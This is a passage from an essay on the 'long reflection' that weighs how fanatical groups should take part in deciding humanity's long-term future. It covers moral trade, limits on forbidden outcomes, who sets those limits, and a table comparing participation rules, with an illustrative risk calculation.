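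If a fanatical group did accept a share, it could still do great harm with it. With 1% of the galaxies, it could punish heretics forever. If suffering counted 100 times as much as happiness, the punishment would outweigh everything good in the other 99%. Dividing the universe fairly by population therefore does not guarantee a good result.

Other people might bargain about most things but regard compromise on one subject as betrayal. The Al-Aqsa Mosque, for example, is the third holiest site in Islam and stands on the holiest site in Judaism. Two groups that each demand sole control of it cannot both succeed. When the parties can't easily divide what they want, Ord suggests that they hold a lottery or that the side that gets its way pay the other, perhaps by giving to a charity of the other's choice. But a believer might think it blasphemous to toss a coin for a holy place. Payment can also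 backfire, as it did with the Israeli settlers and Palestinians who held their claims sacred, so negotiators might do better to look for matching sacrifices.

A fanatic who agrees to a deal may still be a poor partner. Althaus and his co-authors think people believe a fanatic's threats more readily than his promises. If a man thinks you are evil and deserve to die, you have good reason to believe his threat to kill you, and less reason to believe he will keep his word to you. Nazi Germany signed a non-aggression pact with the Soviet Union in 1939 and invaded it two years later. The unbreakable contracts that MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine might solve this problem, but only for fanatics willing to sign them.

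### Who should take part

The most obvious rule is to represent everyone alive equally. Althaus and his co-authors call this a natural "Schelling point", an arrangement that people are likely to settle on because it stands out. It seems fair, and most people could probably accept the result. A wide range of views might also help participants find the moral truth or, if there is none, at least principles that survive criticism from many sides.

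The possibility of trade strengthens the case for including everyone. Suppose that one person in a million holds the correct moral view and wants to act on it. If 1,000 randomly chosen people controlled the future, the chance that any of them held it would be only about 0.1%. If all 8 billion people shared control, about 8,000 such people could bargain with the rest. Trade might also help those who cannot take part themselves. If treating digital minds well required little sacrifice from most people, a minority who cared about digital minds could pay them to do it.

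These reasons apply less well to fanatics. Someone certain that he already has the whole truth may contribute a new argument but will not help to test it. Althaus and his co-authors also expect fanatics to oppose moral trade and bargain in hostile ways, and many would try to lock in their values before others had finished thinking. Giving each person one vote would offer little protection if fanatics became a majority.

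Excluding fanatics would also be dangerous, because by the estimate mentioned earlier it could leave out as many as a billion people, who would then have a reason to fight the process. The authors say they are not suggesting that fanatics must lose all power at any cost, since such absolutism could itself lead to conflict.

One suggested middle course is a long reflection that includes many voices but limits the outcomes it can reach. Someone who wanted to create a hell could argue for it as long as he liked, but no majority could approve it. He would keep his vote on everything else. Participants could also decide one small question at a time instead of settling the whole future at once, so that one mistake need not ruin the rest.

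Limits that apply to everyone would avoid much of the problem of identifying fanatics. But they would work only if someone could enforce them and a temporary majority could not remove them. In Forethought's *Viatopia*, MacAskill suggests that a society on course for a very good future should be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn the structures that keep it there. Long lists of forbidden outcomes could also prevent good trades. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a majority might ban things that it does not care about but that a minority values highly. They compare this to most rich countries criminalising the distribution of psychedelic drugs.

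### Who draws the line

Whoever chooses the limits may be dogmatic too. Readers of the paper on fanaticism raised a version of this worry, citing the American-backed purge of Indonesian communists in 1965 and 1966. One Indonesian reader asked when defending a "good" ideology begins to resemble fanaticism. If American officials had set the rules for a long reflection in 1965, they might well have excluded communists as fanatics and invited some of the people who were killing them.

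The author who blamed the killings on a violation of liberal principles also saw an important difference between liberal and communist systems. Liberal governments that take part in atrocities usually have to evade their own safeguards, as the CIA did when it hid its Cold War operations from Congress and the public. Journalists, courts and voters can later expose what happened, and the United States eventually declassified many of the documents. A party that takes all the power and silences its opponents has removed those safeguards on purpose. In his view, liberal institutions sometimes fail terribly but have earned trust because they do better on average and can recognise their failures.

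This is a good reason to rely on courts and a free press more than on anyone's belief that they are reasonable. It is a weaker defence of letting liberals decide whom to exclude, because the files were declassified decades after the deaths. In a long reflection, a wrongful exclusion might come to light only after the remaining participants had made an irreversible choice.

A rule about who may take part would be easier to defend if it depended on conduct instead of beliefs. Althaus and his co-authors contrast fanatics with Martin Luther King, who held radical views for his time but was open to evidence, built coalitions and opposed violence. By those standards, a peaceful communist could take part but a violent defender of democracy could not. Yet officials can misjudge conduct too. The FBI spied on King for years and treated him as a threat to the country.

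### Two kinds of mistake

The rules for taking part could shut out a correct but unpopular view or let in a group that ends the process. The table compares four possible rules.

| Rule | Risk of shutting out a correct view | Risk of letting in a group that ends the process |
|---|---|---|
| Equal votes, with the majority deciding everything | High: its supporters can speak but may lose every vote | High if a fanatical movement can win a majority |
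| Equal shares of resources, with free trade | Low: its supporters can act on it with their own share | Lower for a takeover by vote, but any group can use its share for threats or cruelty |
| No place for suspected fanatics | High if the view looks fanatical to those in charge | Lower inside the process, but those left out may attack it |
| A voice for everyone, with some outcomes forbidden | Low unless the list forbids what the view requires | Lower if someone can enforce the list |

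How strict the rules for taking part should be depends largely on whether people can correct a wrongful exclusion. Suppose, using invented figures, that a strict test of participants would lower the chance of a takeover from 10% to 5% but raise the chance of excluding the correct view from 5% to 30%. If both outcomes were permanent and equally bad, the strict test would be much worse, with a combined risk of 35% instead of 15%. But if people later reversed nine in ten wrongful exclusions, the strict test would be slightly better, with a combined risk of 8% instead of 10.5%. People would be more likely to notice a wrongful exclusion if the excluded group could still publish its arguments and answer its critics, which is one reason to let everyone join the debate even if some people cannot vote.

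Forbidding outcomes can cause the same kind of mistake. If there is a correct moral view and it would seem alien to most people today, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, a long list of forbidden outcomes written now might well exclude what it recommends. In 1787 the drafters of the United States Constitution barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and barred any amendment to that clause until then. They were experienced politicians seeking a lasting compromise, and they used it to protect one of the worst practices of their time. That restriction at least had an end date. The organisers of a long reflection could limit their list to a few acts, such as torture and the permanent seizure of power, and require later generations to review it.
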